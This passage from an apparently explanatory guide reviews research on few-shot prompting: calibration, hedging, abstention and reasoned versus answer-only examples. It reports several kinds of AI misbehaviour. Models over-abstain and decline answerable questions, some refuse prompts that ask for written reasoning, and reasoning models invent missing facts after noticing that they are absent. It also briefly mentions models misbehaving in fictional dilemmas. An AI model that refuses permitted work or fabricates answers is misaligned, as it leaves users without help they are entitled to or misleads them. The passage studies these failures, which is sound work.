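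Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *On Calibration of Large Language Models* that three examples helped newer models much less. Before each model answered a question, they asked how likely it was to answer correctly. They then compared its estimate with the share of 100 attempts it got right, which removes some luck from the scoring. A model that says 70% and is right in 70 of 100 attempts scores 0 here, whereas its ordinary Brier score on single attempts would average 0.21.

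The questions came from GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and from TriviaQA. The examples came from the training questions of the same set as the question. The table gives this version of the Brier score and, for comparison, the score expected from choosing confidences at random.

| Questions and model | No examples | Three examples | Random confidences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Olmo 3 7B | 0.0444 | 0.0423 | 0.3119 |
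| GSM8K, Qwen3 8B | 0.0455 | 0.0429 | 0.3144 |
| GSM8K, gpt-oss-20b | 0.0247 | 0.0237 | 0.3195 |
| TriviaQA, Olmo 3 7B | 0.2717 | 0.2802 | 0.2745 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen3 8B | 0.2459 | 0.2724 | 0.2865 |
| TriviaQA, gpt-oss-20b | 0.1204 | 0.1217 | 0.2639 |

Examples very slightly improved every model's score on GSM8K and worsened it on TriviaQA. Calibration was easy on GSM8K because the models solved 93% to 96% of the problems, which made high confidence nearly always appropriate. On TriviaQA they were right 49% to 65% of the time, so their confidence had to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Olmo's confidence with examples did this slightly worse than random.

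For some models, internal activity contained more information about what they knew than their stated confidence did. Yang, Wu and colleagues trained a probe, a simple formula that reads this activity, to predict each model's success rate. On TriviaQA it scored between 0.103 and 0.116. The probe had an advantage over prompting because it learned from thousands of questions that each model had attempted many times, while the prompts contained three examples. Still, the result suggests that the internal activity of Olmo and Qwen distinguished hard questions from easy ones, but their stated confidence reflected this poorly. For gpt-oss-20b, stated confidence ranked the questions about as well as the probe did, with a rank correlation of 0.67 against 0.63, and the main problem was that the overall level of confidence was off.

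### Hedging words without doubt

A doubtful phrase in a model's answer may not reflect how unsure the model is. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) tested this in *Navigating the Grey Area*, using prompts without examples. For every question, they made GPT-3 continue from each of 50 phrases, such as "I think it's", so the phrase couldn't depend on whether GPT-3 knew the answer.

Accuracy still changed with the wording. On TriviaQA, GPT-3 was right 42% of the time after "I'm certain it's" and 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's", both below the 63% it scored with no added phrase. Across four sets of questions, GPT-3 averaged 47% after uncertain phrases and 40% after confident ones. The difference was smaller for GPT-4, which scored 82% on TriviaQA with uncertain phrases and 79% with confident ones.

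Zhou and colleagues were surprised to find that GPT-3 answered less accurately after confident phrases than after hedges. In a popular set of training text, they found that uncertain phrases on question-and-answer websites tended to appear in answers, and confident ones in questions. GPT-3 may have responded to the kind of text in which a phrase usually appears. If the effect carries over to examples, sample answers that sound very sure could make a model less accurate as well as less likely to say it is unsure. The higher accuracy after hedges doesn't mean that GPT-3 was assessing its own uncertainty, since the researchers had chosen the hedges.

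### Showing a model its past mistakes

Ordinary sample answers contain no information about how often a particular model is wrong. Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *REHEARSE*, tried to supply it by having each model play a 50-round game and then putting a record of the game in its prompt. In each round, the model answered a question from TruthfulQA with four options and stated a confidence c. The score depended on whether the answer was right:

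right: 30 · log₂(4c)
wrong: 30 · log₂(4(1 − c)/3)

A confidence of 25%, which is right for a pure guess, scores 0 whether the answer is right or wrong. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 55 points and a wrong one loses 87. At 99%, a right answer earns only 60, but a wrong one loses 187. The average score is highest when the stated confidence c equals the actual chance q of being right, because the maximum occurs where q/c = (1 − q)/(1 − c).

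For each round, the record gave the letter the model chose, its confidence, the correct letter and the score. It also gave running totals and a verdict, such as "You are currently overconfident". The record left out the questions, so it could only show the model how far off its confidence had been overall, not which kinds of question it should be less sure about. An instruction after the record told the model to adjust its confidence accordingly.

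Fang and colleagues tested this replay with and without the instruction "Let's think step by step". Adding that instruction is different from including reasoning in the examples. The table averages the results for four models on GSM8K, TriviaQA and a set of difficult multiple-choice questions.

| Added to the prompt | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.5% | 0.311 | 0.318 | 0.641 |
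| Replay of the game | 62.6% | 0.279 | 0.288 | 0.658 |
| Step-by-step instruction | 77.8% | 0.166 | 0.176 | 0.692 |
| Both | 77.4% | 0.130 | 0.166 | 0.677 |

The replay lowered the calibration error whether or not the models reasoned in steps. But when added to the step-by-step instruction, it also slightly lowered the AUROC, which measures how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, from 0.692 to 0.677. Without the instruction, the average AUROC rose a little, but it fell for o3-mini and gpt-oss-20b, the two models that had scored highest on it before the replay. One would expect this pattern, since the replayed record leaves out the questions.

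The step-by-step instruction had the larger effect, but much of it came from making answers more accurate rather than making models less confident. On GSM8K, Gemma 3 27B's accuracy rose from 29.8% to 95.4%, and its calibration error fell from 0.689 to 0.035. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. If that holds here, Gemma's average confidence was about 99% both before and after, so its calibration seems to have improved only because it got more answers right. The instruction slightly raised calibration error for two reasoning models that were already fairly accurate, from 0.101 to 0.105 for o3-mini and from 0.159 to 0.179 for gpt-oss-20b.

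The details of the game made little difference. Ten rounds worked about as well as fifty in tests on two models, and a hundred sometimes worked worse. Fang and colleagues also tried a simpler rule that adds c − 1/4 for a right answer and subtracts it for a wrong one. This rule doesn't reward honesty, although they say it does. A model with probability q of being right scores (2q − 1)(c − 1/4) on average, so at q = 60% it should claim the highest confidence allowed. Even so, the calibration error was only 0.011 higher on average than with the original rule. The models probably responded more to the record of their mistakes, or to being told that they were overconfident, than to the scoring incentives.

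### Declining to answer

A model that can abstain can make two kinds of mistake. It can answer a question it has no grounds to answer, or it can decline one it could have answered, which is called over-abstention. *When Silence Is Golden*, by Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), reports results for two sizes of Qwen2.5 on 1,531 unanswerable reading questions mixed with answerable ones. The version with 1.5 billion weights correctly declined 1,266 of the unanswerable questions, but it also declined 1,047 that had an answer. The version with 7 billion weights correctly declined only 193 and wrongly declined 19. The smaller model looks far better if only the unanswerable questions are counted, because that count leaves out its over-abstention.

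The early gain in truthfulness from telling GPT-3 to reply "I have no comment" came at a similar cost, but it came from an instruction and not from examples. Zhou, Jin and colleagues tested examples more directly. They gave the smaller Qwen2.5 model questions about who held a post or played for a team at a certain time, each with a long passage that might contain the answer. They compared four prompts, and all four told the model to print "No Answer" if there was no correct answer:

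- The first had no examples.
- The second had an answerable example, which asked which team George Moorhouse played for from 1921 to 1923 and gave the answer Tranmere Rovers.
- The third had an unanswerable example, which asked where Josep Rull was detained from June 2019 to June 2020 and gave the reply "No Answer".
- The fourth had both examples.

With only the unanswerable example, the model declined more questions, both those that had no answer and those that had one. The researchers call it "over-prudent". With both examples, it behaved almost as it did with only the answerable one. Similarly, one example each of the cautious and confident advisers cancelled out. Even the answerable example made the model say "No Answer" more often on the easier set of questions, so the model wasn't simply copying the reply it had seen.

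The examples may have failed to make the model more discerning because they contained only a question and a reply, while each test question came with a passage. The question about Josep Rull looks sensible, and nothing in the example shows why it has no answer. A model could learn from it that declining is common, but not how to check whether a passage covers the right dates. Including the passage in the example might have worked better. The test also used only one small model and one example of each kind, so the result is weak evidence about larger models or better examples.

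In training, the share of unanswerable questions can strongly affect how often a model abstains. When only 12.4% of the training questions were unanswerable, the same small model rarely abstained, but at 50% it abstained every time. Examples in a prompt may have a weaker effect, but a developer who includes mostly examples of declining would similarly risk making the model abstain too often.

Larger models have usually abstained too little. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including some with false premises, missing details or no known answer. Even the best models often gave definite answers where they shouldn't have, and larger models weren't reliably better. Two models fine-tuned for reasoning abstained on average 24% less than the versions without that training. They sometimes expressed uncertainty in their reasoning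 and then gave a definite answer.

A carefully written system prompt made models abstain more often, but Kirichenko and colleagues don't think it fixed the models' inability to reason about uncertainty. Their scoring can't show whether such a prompt improves judgement or just phrasing, because it counts "I don't know", a caveat, a partial answer and a request for clarification all as abstention. A model that learned to attach a caveat whenever a question looked odd could score well. The test also includes answerable questions, which would expose a model that hedges on everything, and over-abstention was generally rare. All of the models tested are now old, and current systems may fail at quite different rates.

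### One unanswerable question

A reasoning model may detect that a question is missing information and still answer it. In *AbstentionOPSD*, Li and Gu (2026) describe a problem about the cost of a 36-minute payphone call that gives the rate after the sixteenth minute but not the rate before it. When Qwen3 models work on this problem, their reasoning often mentions the missing rate within a few sentences, but they then make one up and calculate a price. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model made up an answer in more than 40% of the cases where it had detected a missing premise.

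An instruction helped a lot. It contained no examples and had just two sentences, telling the model to answer if the information given was enough and to abstain if it wasn't. Li and Gu then trained the instruction into the model using only the payphone problem. Like the earlier context distillation at Anthropic, their method trains a model without the instruction to match a frozen copy that has it. The difference is that the model learns from its own attempts at the problem. The training makes this quantity as small as possible:

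L(θ) = average over attempts of (1/T) Σₜ D_KL( p_θ(next token | x, attempt so far) ‖ p₀(next token | c, x, attempt so far) )

Here x is the problem, c is the instruction and T is the length of the attempt. The model in training, p_θ, made 32 attempts in each of ten rounds, and the frozen copy, p₀, supplied the target probabilities. Neither was given the right response.

The table shows results on 744 new questions about mathematics, history and science. "Wrongly declined" is the share of answerable questions on which the model abstained.

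| Model and method | Unanswerable questions correctly declined | Answerable questions answered correctly | Answerable questions wrongly declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, unchanged | 53.5% | 84.7% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, instruction in the prompt | 69.6% | 82.6% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, trained on one problem | 64.1% | 83.8% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3 4B, unchanged | 47.0% | 90.6% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 4B, instruction in the prompt | 74.8% | 90.3% | 0.6% |
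| Qwen3 4B, trained on one problem | 86.1% | 87.1% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3 8B, unchanged | 47.8% | 92.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 8B, instruction in the prompt | 78.7% | 90.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 8B, trained on one problem | 85.9% | 89.1% | 2.6% |

For the two larger models, training on one problem beat both the instruction and training on about 1,100 different problems, but it also made the models decline more questions they could have answered. Judging by the percentages, 404 of the questions were unanswerable and 340 were answerable. With training, the 4B model correctly declined 46 more unanswerable questions than it did with the instruction in the prompt, but it got 11 fewer answerable questions right. That trade may be worth making for a pharmacy but not for a homework helper.

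Training used the "one example" 320 times and changed the model's weights, which a few-shot prompt does not do. The result is therefore no reason to expect that one unanswerable question in a prompt would work as well. It does help distinguish detecting a problem with a question from acting on it. Li and Gu report that a probe could detect missing premises from the model's internal activity about equally well before and after training, but the rate at which the model identified a problem and then answered anyway fell nearly tenfold.

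The training problem had to lack information for the model to learn to abstain. When the researchers put the first rate back into the payphone problem and trained on that version, the 4B model declined 45.8% of the unanswerable questions, no better than before. Five short non-mathematical problems with missing information raised the figure to 76.7% on average. Some unanswerable problems had almost no effect, mostly intricate puzzles on which even the copy with the instruction did not readily abstain. So the gap had to be clear, but the problem's subject didn't have to match the questions the model would face later.

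### When should the model ask?

Declining the payphone problem makes sense in an exam, but in a conversation the model could ask what the first rate was. Kirichenko and colleagues describe a more serious case, in which an owner has a vet's prescription in milligrams per kilogram and asks how much to give the dog. The answer depends on the dog's weight, which the owner can probably find out. "I don't know" would be an honest reply, but it wouldn't tell the owner to find out the weight.

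A good question depends on how sure the model is and on what a mistake would cost. Let p be the chance that the most likely reading of the user's message is the right one. Count a right answer as worth 1 and a wrong answer as costing h, and let c be the cost to the user of having to reply to a question. If the reply settles the matter, asking is worth 1 − c. Answering straight away is worth p − (1 − p)h on average. So asking is better when

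(1 − p)(1 + h) > c

Suppose having to answer a question reduces the value of a right answer to the user by a fifth, so c = 0.2. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, h is 1, and the model should ask when p is below 90%. If a wrong answer is 19 times as bad, it should ask when p is below 99%. When there is nobody to ask, the model can either answer or abstain, and abstaining has a value of 0. It should answer only if p is above h/(1 + h), which is 50% in the first case and 95% in the second.

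These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why good calibration isn't enough to decide when a model should ask. Two chatbots that are each 95% confident in their reading of a message should behave differently if one recommends films and the other medicines. The sample answer about the cold and flu sachet, which asks which remedy the customer has, is consistent with a confidence threshold of either 90% or 99%. To show where the threshold is, a prompt needs examples close to it on both sides. An instruction can also state that the model should ask sooner when the risk is greater.

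AbstentionBench can't measure how well examples teach a model to ask first, because it gives a clarifying question the same credit as a plain refusal. A test of asking would need to check whether the model asked about the fact that mattered and whether it used the reply to give a better answer. It would also need to include questions that need no clarification, so that a model couldn't do well by asking every time. The small Qwen2.5 model declined too often after seeing one unanswerable example, and a model that has seen only examples of clarifying questions might similarly start asking every user for clarification.

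The results on reasoning models give some reason to think examples can get a model to ask first. If a model has already written in its reasoning that the user didn't say which remedy they have, an example only needs to show what to do next, which should be easier than teaching the model to notice the gap. This doesn't help when the model never considers a second reading. If the chatbot takes "something for my cold" to mean only paracetamol, it has no doubt to express, and a hedged sample answer won't make it consider that the customer might have Nurofen Cold & Flu.

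## Do examples that show reasoning work better than examples that show only answers?

When the sample answer is a question about which cold remedy the customer has, it shows that asking was the right response, but not why. Many policies would have led to the same question. Common advice is therefore to write reasoned examples, which also show the considerations behind the answer, so that the model can infer which policy the developer meant. *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (2021), which is about training models rather than prompting them, similarly describes explanations as "a further specification of the task".

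### One reply, two examples

Suppose that the pharmacy's developer uses the message about the cold as a sample question: "I took ibuprofen this morning. Can I take something for my cold tonight?" An answer-only example would pair it with this:

> Which cold remedy do you have in mind? If you're not sure what's in it, a pharmacist can check.

A reasoned example would end with the same reply but put this before it:

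> "Something" could mean paracetamol, which is safe with ibuprofen, or a cold remedy, which may contain ibuprofen or a related painkiller. The safe answer depends on which it is, and only the user knows. Asking takes a few seconds, and a wrong guess could harm them.

The customer would see the same reply in both examples, but the examples could lead to different behaviour when the question changes. Suppose the next customer asks whether they can take paracetamol after ibuprofen. The answer-only example fits the policy "ask whenever someone wants to combine medicines", and a model that picked up this policy would ask a needless question. The reasoned example counts against asking here, because this message has only one reading and the answer is yes.

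Another customer takes naproxen for a bad knee and asks if they can have something for a headache. The message mentions neither ibuprofen nor a cold, so a model that had learned to ask about cold remedies might simply agree. The considerations in the reasoned example still apply, since "something" could be ibuprofen, which is an NSAID like naproxen. But a reasoned example can also fall short. If a parent writes that their toddler has just swallowed a handful of ibuprofen tablets, the reply should send them to emergency help at once. The reasoning in the example covers the time it takes to ask a question, but only as a few seconds, with no indication that seconds might matter.

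The odds calculation of Tong and colleagues makes the argument more exact. Let x be the sample question, y the answer and r the reasoning. A reasoned example multiplies the odds of a rival policy t against the intended policy t* by

P(r, y | x, t) / P(r, y | x, t*) = [P(y | x, t) / P(y | x, t*)] × [P(r | x, y, t) / P(r | x, y, t*)]

An answer-only example contributes just the first bracket. If both policies give the same answer, that bracket equals 1, and no number of such examples will distinguish them. But if the reasoning is ten times as likely under the intended policy, one reasoned example turns even odds into 10 to 1, and two turn them into 100 to 1. This works only if the reasons are specific. "It's best to be careful" fits every cautious policy about equally well, so it would leave the odds about the same.

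Si and colleagues' experiment provides the most direct support. Short reasons in the examples steered text-davinci-002 better than an instruction or unambiguous examples did. The model is old and was choosing between only two labels, but the result is what we would expect if the argument is right.

Reasoned examples also lead the model to write out its own reasoning before it answers, which can help even when the developer's intent is clear. Most of the research is about this effect, so a result in favour of reasoned examples may be weak evidence that they convey a policy.

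### The original comparison

The best-known comparison is *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which gave models the same examples with and without reasoning. For school maths, it used eight problems and added a few sentences of working to each for the version with reasoning. The table shows accuracy for the largest version of Google's PaLM (540 billion weights) and for the GPT-3 model text-davinci-002.

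| Questions | PaLM, answer-only | PaLM, reasoned | GPT-3, answer-only | GPT-3, reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 17.9% | 56.9% | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| Maths problems with one step | 94.1% | 94.1% | 90.9% | 88.8% |
| Everyday common sense (CSQA) | 78.1% | 79.9% | 79.5% | 73.5% |
| Is this sentence about sport plausible? | 80.5% | 95.4% | 69.6% | 82.4% |
| Planning a robot's actions from a request | 80.8% | 91.7% | 81.7% | 87.5% |

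Examples that show reasoning helped a lot on problems that take several steps, but not on problems that take one. With them, GPT-3 scored six points lower on everyday common sense. All seven models with fewer than ten billion weights did worse on GSM8K with reasoned examples than with answer-only ones, and they tended to write fluent but illogical steps.

The robot task is the most like interpreting an unclear request. In one sample, a person asks for something that isn't a fruit. The reasoning is that they want something to eat, so the plan is for the robot to fetch an energy bar. Examples with reasoning helped both models on this task, which is mildly encouraging. But the robot in that sample acts on a guess about what the person wants, whereas the pharmacy's chatbot should sometimes ask.

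The results also depended on who wrote the reasoning. Three of the researchers each wrote their own version for the same examples. All three versions beat answer-only examples on the maths tests, but on a puzzle about flipping coins, their accuracy ranged from 71.4% to 99.6%, compared with 50% for answer-only examples, the same as guessing. When the task was to reverse a list of five items, two of the researchers never found reasoning that worked, and a third found reasoning that let the model solve it perfectly.

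### Why the reasoning has to come before the answer

Each new token depends only on the text before it. If the reasoning r comes first, the probability of a reply to question x, given the examples D, is

P(r, y | x, D) = P(r | x, D) · P(y | x, r, D)

and the answer y depends on r. If the answer comes first, the probability is

P(y, r | x, D) = P(y | x, D) · P(r | x, y, D)

When the model gives its answer first, the probability of that answer doesn't depend on the reasoning, r. Reasoning written afterwards can justify the answer but can't change it. Suppose a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. A model that writes "3" after the first step can use that number in the second, while a model that answers immediately has to do both steps before it writes anything.

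When Wei and colleagues moved the reasoning in their examples to after the answer, accuracy on GSM8K was about the same as with no reasoning. They also replaced the reasoning with a row of dots, to see if the model just needed more tokens before answering, and that didn't help either. Writing only an equation before the answer helped with simple problems but not much with GSM8K, where turning the story into an equation is the hard part.

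When the examples gave the reasoning after the answer, the model did no better than with examples that showed only answers, even though it could still read all the reasoning. So on school maths, the benefit came from the model writing out its reasoning before answering, rather than from reading the examples' reasoning. That makes sense, because a maths problem leaves little doubt about what the developer wants.

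The benefit of showing reasoning is less certain on reading tasks. Wei and colleagues note that earlier researchers, including Lampinen and colleagues (2022), usually put explanations after the answers. The model then answers before it explains, so any benefit has to come from the explanations in the prompt. Ye and Durrett (2022) tried both orders on three tasks in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*. In the first, the model solved made-up puzzles. For example, it read that Danielle is a student and Mary hangs out with Danielle, and had to work out who hangs out with a student. In the second, it answered questions about paragraphs mixed with misleading ones. In the third, it judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. The table gives accuracy for text-davinci-002 and for an older post-trained model, text-davinci-001.

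| Model and task | Answers only | Reason, then answer | Answer, then reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001, puzzles | 54.8% | 58.5% | 53.6% |
| text-davinci-001, paragraphs | 53.2% | 58.2% | 51.5% |
| text-davinci-001, sentence pairs | 56.8% | 41.8% | 59.4% |
| text-davinci-002, puzzles | 72.0% | 86.9% | 81.1% |
| text-davinci-002, paragraphs | 77.7% | 82.4% | 77.2% |
| text-davinci-002, sentence pairs | 69.1% | 75.6% | 69.4% |

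On the puzzles, text-davinci-002 gained 15 points when explanations came before the answer and 9 points when they came after, too late to affect it. Seeing explanations in the examples therefore helped on the puzzles even when the model didn't reason first. On the other two tasks, it gained only when it reasoned first. However, reasoning first lowered the older model's score on the sentence pairs by 15 points. These figures are averages over three to five random sets of examples, and results varied by several points between sets, so the small differences mean little.

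An instruction about style can accidentally make a model answer before it reasons. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. With a ten-line system prompt that told it to set out the situation and the task before recommending an action, the model correctly said to drive in all 100 trials. Jo then put the same method into a prompt of more than 60 lines for a job interview coaching product. The model was right in none of 20 trials with one user's profile in the prompt, and in 6 of 20 with another's. The long prompt also told the model to "lead with specifics". In one manual test, the model began with "Short answer: Walk", then noted that the car has to be at the car wash, and ended by recommending driving.

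That reply fits Jo's explanation that the model committed to an answer too early. But the long prompt differed in many other ways, including a persona and strict length rules, and the test used only one trick question. The test also used instructions rather than examples, with Sonnet's separate thinking turned off. A reasoning model that thinks before it replies can put its conclusion first without the same problem. For a model that doesn't, a house style that puts the answer in the first sentence conflicts with examples that show reasoning before the answer.

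### Does the sample reasoning have to be right?

In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) rewrote the reasoning in their examples so that it made no sense but still ended in the right answer. One problem asks how many chocolates are left if Leah has 32, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. Instead of adding 32 and 42, the new reasoning subtracts 32 from 42 to get 10, adds 35 to get 45, and then subtracts an unexplained 6 to reach 39. Other versions kept the steps but scrambled their order, or replaced them with steps about unrelated people and numbers. The table shows text-davinci-002's scores on 800 problems from GSM8K and on 125 two-step factual questions, such as naming someone's grandchild. The factual score measures overlap with the right answer.

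| Reasoning in the examples | School maths | Two-step facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4 | 20.6 |
| Correct | 48.5 | 45.2 |
| Invalid | 39.5 | 39.4 |
| Correct steps in scrambled order | 23.1 | 33.8 |
| Steps about something unrelated | 11.0 | 23.9 |

When the examples contained invalid reasoning, the model kept 81% of its score in maths and 87% on the factual questions. It could get part of that score without any reasoning, however. Counting only the gain from adding reasoning, it kept 73% in maths and 76% on the factual questions, so the common claim that invalid reasoning keeps 80 to 90% of the benefit is too high. When the model got an answer right, its own reasoning was nearly always sound, so it can't have been imitating the logic of the examples. The examples seem to have prompted it to work through the question in ordered steps, which it could already do. Min and colleagues' result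 with random labels has a similar explanation.

A developer should still be careful when writing reasons for conduct. A maths problem determines the right method by itself, so the model can ignore a bad demonstration. In the ibuprofen example, several policies are sensible, and the reasons are supposed to show which one the developer wants. If the sample reasoning were "the user mentions ibuprofen, so I should ask", the model would have no other evidence that the developer meant something else.

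In *Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Chia, Chen and colleagues (2023) used prompts with four examples, each containing a correct explanation and a wrong one labelled as wrong. They made the wrong explanations by shuffling the numbers or names in the correct ones. They tested an early 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo on seven sets of questions, five of which appear here.

| Questions | Answers only | Correct reasoning | Correct and wrong reasoning |
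|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 27.4% | 69.2% | 79.0% |
| SVAMP (simpler maths problems) | 69.3% | 67.2% | 81.6% |
| ASDiv (simpler maths problems) | 75.8% | 70.8% | 84.4% |
| Bamboogle (two-step facts) | 12.0% | 40.8% | 56.8% |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no facts) | 59.4% | 55.8% | 66.2% |

Adding the wrong explanations helped on every set, but it isn't clear that the model learned which mistakes to avoid. In a preliminary test on GSM8K, five quite different kinds of wrong explanation all raised accuracy, to between 76% and 80%. Perhaps labelling an explanation as wrong just made the model more careful, or perhaps the extra text helped. The main comparison has no condition with two correct explanations, which would have helped to distinguish these possibilities.

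Examples with correct reasoning did worse than answer-only examples on three of the seven sets, all of which the model already handled fairly well by answering directly. So even in 2023, it was wrong to say that reasoned examples were better in general.

### Stronger models need less showing

Today's assistants were trained on a great deal of step-by-step reasoning, and most will reason if told to. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, asked whether reasoned examples still help. They tested post-trained open models, including the Qwen2.5 series with up to 72 billion parameters, on GSM8K and harder competition problems. Every prompt told the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box. Some prompts also contained up to eight reasoned examples.

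Once Cheng and colleagues fixed an error in their scoring program, the prompt without examples did as well as the others or better in most cases. The program had taken the last number in a reply as the answer. Without examples, the models followed the instruction to put their answers in a box, which the program didn't check, so it marked correct answers as wrong. The examples had seemed to help mainly because they taught the models to write answers in a form the program could read. Several ways of choosing better examples made no real difference. Solutions written by two stronger models, Qwen2.5-Max and DeepSeek-R1, worked better as examples than the usual ones, but only occasionally better than no examples.

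Weak and old models, such as Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) and Llama 2 (7 billion), still gained clearly from reasoned examples under the corrected scoring. This agrees with the earlier results and suggests that the benefit has shrunk because newer models no longer need the help.

Cheng and colleagues tested whether the stronger models were using the examples at all by replacing half of the tokens in the examples with "XXX", shuffling all the words, or replacing every word. In most settings accuracy hardly fell, and the largest Qwen model sometimes did slightly better with half the tokens missing. They conclude that strong models tend to ignore examples and follow the instruction. One of their own results suggests that this conclusion is too strong. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights made 183 mistakes on GSM8K with no examples and 182 with eight, but only 91 of these were on the same problems.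 So the examples did affect what the model wrote, but they caused about as many mistakes as they prevented, which any change to the prompt might have done.

More importantly, this study compares reasoned examples with no examples, not with answer-only ones. Answer-only examples might work against an instruction to reason, because they show replies that skip the reasoning. In Wan and colleagues' sarcasm test, they did lead the model to skip its reasoning. That helped there, but it would probably hurt accuracy on a maths problem. For a strong model without a reasoning model's extra training, reasoned examples may therefore be better than answer-only ones but no better than a one-sentence instruction to reason.

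In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) tested more cleanly whether sample reasoning can teach a model anything new. They trained a model with 5 billion weights only on text suitable for American elementary schools, so they knew roughly what it had seen. They then gave it three hand-written worked solutions for each type of maths problem. Its answers became shorter, like the samples, but its accuracy rose only a little on elementary problems and not at all on more advanced ones. When they gave the model an explanation of the method instead of worked solutions, neither its answers nor its accuracy changed. Larger models are better at learning from prompts, so the result may not apply to them, but it agrees with the evidence that examples mostly bring out abilities a model already has.

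### Examples for reasoning models

A reasoning model thinks at length even when the examples show only answers. Examples that show reasoning could still show it which policy to follow, but they might also interfere with the model's own, better reasoning. *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 warned that such examples might make it perform worse. Ge and colleagues tested this warning on smaller models that DeepSeek had trained to reason in the same way. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 difficult competition problems.

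| Model | No examples | One example | Three examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, 1.5 billion weights | 3% | 13% | 10% | 7% |
| R1, 7 billion | 7% | 23% | 20% | 20% |
| R1, 14 billion | 7% | 37% | 23% | 33% |
| R1, 32 billion | 10% | 57% | 30% | 43% |

A single worked solution took the largest model from 3 problems to 17. This may not refute DeepSeek's warning, because the scores without examples are suspiciously low. The prompt for these models was just the word "Question", the problem and the word "Answer", and many of the replies contained fewer than 30 tokens of thinking. Other replies contained too much. On AIME, the 32-billion-parameter model averaged 414 phrases such as "Wait" per problem, which suggests that it was often stuck in a loop. Ge and colleagues always chose the most probable token, which tends to cause repetition. With five examples, the average fell to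 2.6.

One of their other models had a prompt closer to ordinary chat, with parts labelled "User" and "Assistant". This model had only 8 billion weights, but it solved 37% of the AIME problems without examples, far more than the 32-billion model. Five examples lowered its score to 23%. The two models were built from different base models, so the labels may not explain the difference between them. Still, the pattern suggests that examples helped when the prompt alone failed to trigger the model's normal reasoning and hurt when the prompt alone was enough.

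Ge and colleagues also found that reasoned examples made the models think for about as long as the examples did. On one set of problems, correct answers clustered around 100 tokens of thinking. An example with three sentences of reasoning about ibuprofen could encourage a reasoning model to stop after three sentences, when it might have considered the customer's blood pressure if it had thought longer.

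A different test was less favourable to examples. *Absurd World* (Albright, Muktadir and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models written commentaries on football shoot-outs with odd rules, such as a point for every miss, and asked who had won. Adding three correct question-and-answer pairs to the prompt lowered average accuracy from 94.6% to 81.8%. The comparison was unfair, because the questions in the prompts with examples came from the half that the models had found harder. But that can't explain the whole drop, because even if every mistake made without examples had been in the harder half, average accuracy there would have been about 89%. The unfairness hardly matters for the full DeepSeek-R1, which answered every question correctly without examples but scored between 88% and 98% with them, depending on the rules.

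R1 lost accuracy when given examples, as its developers had warned. It is less clear what this means for examples that show reasoning, because Albright and colleagues say only that the sample answers were correct, not whether they included reasoning. If the samples were answers without reasoning, the models may have copied their brevity, and the result would be evidence against answer-only examples in particular.

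Anthropic still recommends examples for models that think. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers Claude models up to Fable 5.1, advises developers to present each example as a problem, the method to apply and the expected answer. It adds that worked examples influence how Claude approaches similar problems in its own thinking. For the ibuprofen message, the method might be:

> Work out what the user could mean. If the safe answer depends on the meaning and nothing is urgent, ask which one the user intends. Otherwise, answer.

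This is shorter than a record of someone's thoughts and easier to apply to the question about naproxen. It is in effect an instruction with an example attached. The page gives no measurements, so the advice rests on Anthropic's experience with its own models. The same page recommends asking Claude in general terms to think thoroughly, rather than giving it a hand-written plan, because its reasoning is often better than the steps a person would prescribe. That is a reason to keep the method brief and use it for what the model can't work out alone, such as how much risk the pharmacy will accept.

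The older kind of reasoned example may also cause refusals. Anthropic warns that some recent models, including Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, may decline a prompt that asks them to write out their reasoning in the reply. A sample answer that begins with several sentences of reasoning is close to such a request.

### Accuracy is not conduct

Almost all the results so far measure whether a model correctly answers questions that have a right answer. Researchers also judged Medprompt, which uses reasoned examples on medical exam questions, by its accuracy. In REHEARSE, step-by-step reasoning improved calibration, but largely by improving accuracy. None of these studies tests whether reasoned examples work better than answer-only examples at getting a model to ask a useful question, decline at the right time or stay calm with a frightened customer. The case for using reasoned examples to guide conduct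 therefore rests mainly on the argument about policies and on Si and colleagues' experiment with labels.

The lack of evidence matters because sample reasoning serves different purposes in maths and in conduct. In maths, it is most useful to a model that can't yet solve the problem unaided. In conduct, a strong model may be able to follow any of a dozen policies but lack information about which one the pharmacy wants. Reasons could still help there, even though they no longer help such a model with maths. They could also add nothing to a clear instruction, and nobody seems to have tested this.

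Some evidence about conduct comes from training rather than prompting. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models then almost never misbehaved on a test that placed them in fictional dilemmas of their own. They also behaved better after training on stories about well-behaved AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should act and why. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved the test score but made no difference in separate audits.

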